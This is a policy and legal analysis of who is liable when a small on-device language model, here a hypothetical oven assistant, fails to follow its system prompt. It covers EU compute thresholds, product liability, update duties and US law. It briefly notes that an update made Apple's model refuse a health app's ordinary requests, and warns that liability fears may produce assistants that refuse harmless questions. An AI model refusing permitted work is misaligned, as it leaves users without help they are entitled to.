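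Regulating only how models are used depends on having someone to regulate, such as a manufacturer, a hosting site or a culprit the police can find, and on acting before the damage is too great. Fraud and fake images mostly meet these conditions. This approach would fail if a small model could help someone working alone and offline to kill many people, because no product rule would apply and punishment would come too late.

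## Who is legally responsible for a small model in a product

A product has a seller whom the authorities or an injured customer can pursue. If an oven's assistant causes harm, the company that trained the model, anyone who fine-tuned it, the owner of the platform it runs on, or a guest whose prompts led to the harm might share the blame. As of December 2026, laws written for advanced AI models require little of any of these parties when the model is small. Laws on defective and unsafe products apply regardless of the model's size, and they place most of the responsibility on the oven's maker.

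### Thresholds that small models do not reach

Lawmakers usually decide which AI models to regulate closely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a standard approximation for dense language models:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 3 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²³ operations. The same formula shows how much text such a model would need to reach each legal threshold:

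| Threshold (operations) | Legal effect | Tokens needed by a 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU: indicates a general-purpose AI model | 5.6 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumption of "systemic risk" | 556 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | California: frontier model | 5,560 trillion |

The example model passes the first threshold but has only 1/37 of the compute needed for the second and 1/370 of that needed for the third. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act will place similar duties on large frontier developers above the same revenue level from January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large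 frontier developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports. A company such as Google can fall under these laws because of its largest models, but its phone-sized models are still not frontier models.

Lawmakers left small models out on purpose because these rules address catastrophic risks from the most capable systems. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated but the Commission had not committed to doing so. An update would probably raise the threshold, which would leave small models even further below it.

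Even the lowest compute threshold does not predict whether a model will follow a system prompt. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10²³ operations and puts it above the threshold. Another is larger, at 3.8 billion parameters, but falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² operations.

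### What the developer of a small model owes

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model and supplies it in the EU under its own name is the model's "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what every provider must do: keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires the model to refuse requests or follow instructions. Only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

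These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. Models on the market before the rules applied have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The 10²³ figure comes from the guidelines, which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both kinds of documentation and from appointing a representative. They must still have the copyright policy and the training summary. Because of the exemption, they do not have to tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, which is the duty that would have helped the oven's maker most.

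Under the European Commission's interpretation, the exemption also requires a license that does not restrict how people use the model, apart from terms on attribution and on sharing copies under similar terms. A developer whose license required device makers to run a safety test before sale would therefore probably lose the exemption.

When a small model is distilled from a large teacher, the teacher's compute mostly does not count toward the small model's total. For the 10²³ indicator, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the student's weights. For the 10²⁵ presumption, it also counts the operations the teacher uses to generate private training data, including samples the developer discards, but not the compute that trained the teacher. A teacher with 200 billion parameters that generates a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, uses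 4 × 10²³ operations, which is far below 10²⁵.

A 3-billion-parameter student trained on only that trillion tokens would need 1.8 × 10²² operations of its own, which is also below the 10²³ threshold. But the threshold is only an indicator, and a student below it is still a general-purpose model if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers hope distillation will produce that range of abilities.

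### When a modifier takes over the developer's duties

An oven maker that fine-tunes the model could in theory become the provider of a new one. The Commission's indicator is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute, here 9 × 10²² operations. If the maker doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations instead.

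Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below either threshold. Training three times on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each processes 30 million tokens and takes at most about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 170,000 times too few. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion today and calls it "primarily forward-looking". Anyone whose modification did meet it would have to document only that modification.

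Someone who trains away a model's refusals also stays far below the one-third compute threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the required degree of change is decided case by case. The more natural reading is that removing refusals leaves the model's capabilities the same and makes them easier to use, though a regulator could argue that it adds new ones.

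Even if an oven maker does no training, the Commission treats it as the model's provider when the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market and the maker puts the model in an oven sold there.

### What changed in 2026

The AI Act puts its heaviest product duties on "high-risk" systems. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

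AI that is part of a product is high-risk if it is a "safety component", the product falls under one of the listed safety laws, and that law requires a third-party assessment. The amendment narrowed the first condition, so a component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes AI meant solely for convenience or user assistance, such as an assistant that suggests recipes. But the definition of a safety component also covers one whose failure endangers people or property. A language model could meet that description if it were the only thing keeping an oven below 230 °C, but its failure would not create this danger if the firmware enforced the limit.

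An ordinary electric oven with no radio is excluded for another reason, which is that the EU's law on low-voltage equipment is not on the list. The laws on toys, radio equipment and medical devices are on it, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), so the question matters more for a talking toy with Wi-Fi or a hospital robot.

Robots often count as machinery, which the amendment treats separately. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that most of the AI Act's requirements will no longer apply to machinery directly. The Commission must write equivalent ones into the EU's Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. That regulation applies from January 20, 2027, according to AREA's timetable (2026). It leaves most household appliances to the low-voltage rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that makers of AI machinery must meet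 all of the regulation's essential health and safety requirements, even though they still lack harmonized technical standards. Toy makers have until August 1, 2030 to comply with the EU's new toy safety regulation, which extends their safety assessments to children's mental health.

Some of the AI Act's rules already cover small models. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The oven's maker can comply by playing a recorded sentence, without relying on the model. Companies must also mark synthetic text and speech in a machine-readable way, and the four-month transition for systems already on sale ended on December 2. The Commission's guidance suggests that a device may be exempt from this rule when marking is not technically feasible and people consume the output immediately, knowing it comes from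 an AI. That seems to fit an oven's spoken replies.

The amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of real people without their consent. The ban covers a general-purpose image model if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The regulation's examples of precautions are much the same methods available to a device maker: data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design, output controls, runtime guardrails, content filters and usage restrictions. To be adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider that relied on a prompt its model ignored would fail that test. The rule does not apply to ovens, but it shows how EU lawmakers think about safeguards when setting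 a standard for them.

### Liability when someone is hurt

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products will matter more to the oven's maker than the AI Act does. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for national governments to write it into their own law. The old directive of 1985 still covers any oven the maker first supplies on or before that date, even if the maker goes on selling identical ovens afterward.

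Liability under the directive does not depend on negligence. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, as the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* sets out. Software counts as a product, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The main parties around the oven stand as follows:

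| Party | Position under the new directive |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Liable if the model was a defective component that made the oven defective, unless the fault lay in the oven's design |
| Modifier | Liable for substantial changes made outside the original maker's control before supplying the product again |
| Oven maker | Liable for the whole oven, including the model inside it |
| Platform owner | Liable for components it supplies; an online marketplace can be liable if it acts like a seller |
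| Owner | Carelessness can reduce the owner's compensation |
| Guest | A trick by a guest does not reduce what the maker owes the owner |

An open-weight developer may also avoid liability because the directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If an oven maker builds such software into a product, only the oven maker is liable for the software's defects. It is debatable whether a large company that gives away model weights to attract customers is acting outside a commercial activity, and no court has decided the question.

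Breaking each of the oven's three rules would lead to a very different legal case. Suppose the maker relied on the prompt to enforce the 230 °C limit, a guest asked for 260 °C, and the kitchen burned. People are entitled to expect that an oven will not start a fire when someone asks for too high a temperature, so the family has a strong claim. The maker could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that would be very hard to establish because published tests show that small models often break rules in their prompts. The maker's contract with the model developer might shift the cost between the two companies, but it can't limit what the family recovers.

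If the oven discusses football, it has broken the maker's rule, but nobody has suffered damage and nobody has a claim.

Liability is hardest to determine when the assistant gives wrong medical advice, such as telling a parent to give a dose of ibuprofen that harms a child. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), the Court of Justice considered a newspaper tip that injured a reader by recommending grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. It was applying the old directive, but the preamble to the new one also says that information is not a product. The oven's maker would argue that the oven works perfectly and only its words were wrong. The family would reply that the words came from software, that software is now a product, and that software which invents doses is unsafe by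 design. The question is unsettled, but the family's argument seems better because an editor approves what a newspaper prints, while the oven's software generates the advice itself.

The family would also have trouble proving what the oven told the parent if it kept no logs. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, but the family would still have to convince the court that the conversation took place. If the maker stored the last few days of commands and replies on the device, with the owner's consent, the record would help whichever side is telling the truth.

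The directive does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even when it is not at fault, but not for lost money. If a phone agent sends $300 to the wrong person, the phone's owner has to rely on the contract or payment law, or prove negligence.

A separate EU proposal from 2022, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, Socialist and Green members called for new liability legislation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call "cheap, dangerous junk". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the center-right,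 answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. The charger is a weak example for a new law, since existing law already covers a charger that burns down a kitchen. The case for new legislation is stronger for money lost through AI agents, for harm during testing before anything is sold, and for systems built by several companies that can each blame another. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses this last problem with Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member.

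### Updates for a device that is seldom online

Under the new directive, a maker remains responsible for a product after the sale if it still controls the product. Control includes being able to supply software updates, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, and a missing update can make a product defective. The directive does not require updates, and a maker is not responsible if the owner fails to install an update it supplied. In most cases an injured person loses the right to claim ten years after the product went on the market.

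This leaves the maker's position unclear when an oven has no connection. The maker might say that it has no control because it cannot reach the oven. A family's lawyer would answer that the maker chose to build it that way, and could have mailed a memory stick or sent a technician. A maker with a good customer register, whose customers all received a notice and a simple way to install the fix, would be in a much better position than one that posted a file on its website.

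The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes update duties on makers of products with digital elements. Since September 11, 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). From December 11, 2027, they must also handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. That period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the product has a shorter life. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

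The Act covers products whose expected use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. It may therefore not cover a fully sealed oven, but it probably covers the same oven with a USB port for updates. This gives a maker a small reason to leave out the port, but doing so would be unwise because the port is also the maker's best evidence that it could repair a dangerous fault.

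It is also unclear when a failure to follow the prompt counts as a vulnerability, which the Act treats as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Answering a question about football does not count, but a failure that lets a phrase played through a television heat up thousands of ovens could well. If the maker sets the temperature and time limits in firmware, it has less to report and repair, and the oven stays reasonably safe even if nobody updates the model.

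### American law

In the United States, product liability is mostly governed by state law, which generally holds makers liable for defective designs and for failing to warn of dangers. An oven is clearly a product, so the family with the burned kitchen would have an ordinary product liability claim. Courts are still deciding how far product liability law applies to software alone. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed claims about the design of a chatbot app to go forward as product claims, but the parties later settled.

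Advice raises the same difficulty as in Europe. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the contents of a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. An oven's spoken answers could fall into either category, since a baking temperature looks more like the chart and a remark about medicine looks more like the book.

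Companion-chatbot laws apply to products based on what they do, regardless of model size. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. It also adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes a stand-alone voice-controlled device that does not sustain a relationship with its user or tend to provoke emotional responses. The oven should qualify for that exception if its assistant stays businesslike.

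A companion toy with an offline model probably does not qualify. Nobody is watching the conversation, so its maker has to build a toy that can detect the warning signs itself. A classifier that triggers a fixed, recorded message does this more dependably than an instruction in the prompt.

### Platform terms and local processing

An app developer who uses the model built into a phone also has to follow the platform owner's terms. Apple publishes acceptable-use requirements for its Foundation Models framework, and Google has a prohibited-use policy for its generative AI, including Gemini Nano, the model built into many Android phones. The platform owner can enforce these contracts by removing an app from its store, but they give an injured user little basis for a lawsuit, and they don't apply to an oven that runs a downloaded model.

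Local processing doesn't settle who is responsible. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, examined public documentation for four systems: Apple's on-device framework, Apple's private cloud, Gemini Nano on Android, and Microsoft's Recall, which stores and indexes snapshots of a user's screen. They argue that running a model locally determines only where the computation happens, not which data the assistant combines, what it keeps, which actions it takes, whether it passes a request to a server, or what changes after an update.

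Chung and Badhe, who work for Google, rated four systems from 0 to 3 on five kinds of control. All four got a 1 both for limiting access to data and for keeping different contexts apart. They could not rate any of the four on control of tools or of transfers to a server, because the documents left too much unresolved. They ran no tests on devices, so the ratings measure what companies have documented, not how well the systems protect people.

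Responsibility for a single feature can be divided between the platform and the app's developer. Android isolates each app's requests to Gemini Nano and does not keep them, but the app is still responsible for what it retrieves, stores and does. Apple's framework passes a model's request to a tool, but the app's developer wrote the tool. In the oven, local processing means that audio from the kitchen does not reach a server, but the assistant could still repeat to a guest what the owner asked yesterday if the maker's software stored the conversation.

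### Placing the duty on the device maker

The main argument for making the device maker responsible is that it can prevent the harm. The oven's maker chose a 3-billion-parameter model, wrote the prompt and knows why 230 °C is the limit. It can add a temperature check to the firmware for almost nothing, and it can spread the cost of rare injuries across the price of every oven. The model's developer may not know the oven exists. The maker is also easy to find, unlike someone who uploads a modified model under a false name.

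A maker that relied on the system prompt alone is in a particularly weak legal position, because testing the model with a few hundred questions before sale would have shown that it does not reliably follow the prompt. Not knowing how language models work is a poor excuse for a company that sells them, though it might excuse someone who owns the product.

Device makers have some fair objections. They did not train the model, and the open-source exemption means its developer may not have to tell them where it fails. A firm that sells 5,000 ovens can't easily test ten languages and a dozen ways of phrasing every request. Strict liability for what an assistant says could also lead firms to build assistants that refuse anything to do with the body, including useful questions such as how to cool a burn.

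The lack of information is a good reason to require more from model developers, but not to release the device maker from its duty. EU lawmakers could, for example, require every developer of a small general-purpose model to publish how often it follows a system prompt, including in its compressed versions, with no exemption for open weights. A developer would run the tests once, and thousands of device makers could use the results. The concern about excessive refusals is harder to address until the courts decide whether bad advice is a defect. In the meantime, cautious makers will probably block more than they need to, or use answers that a doctor has checked.

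The objection is strongest when the product's maker does not control the model. Apple's model began refusing the health app's requests on a test version of iOS, although the app's developer had changed nothing and could not go back to the old model. If the new model had given dangerous answers instead, the developer would have been the obvious target for a claim, even though only Apple could have tested the update before it reached every app. The EU's rule on defective components would let an injured user in Europe bring a claim against Apple as well, but no court has yet applied the rule to a model that a phone supplies to other companies' apps.
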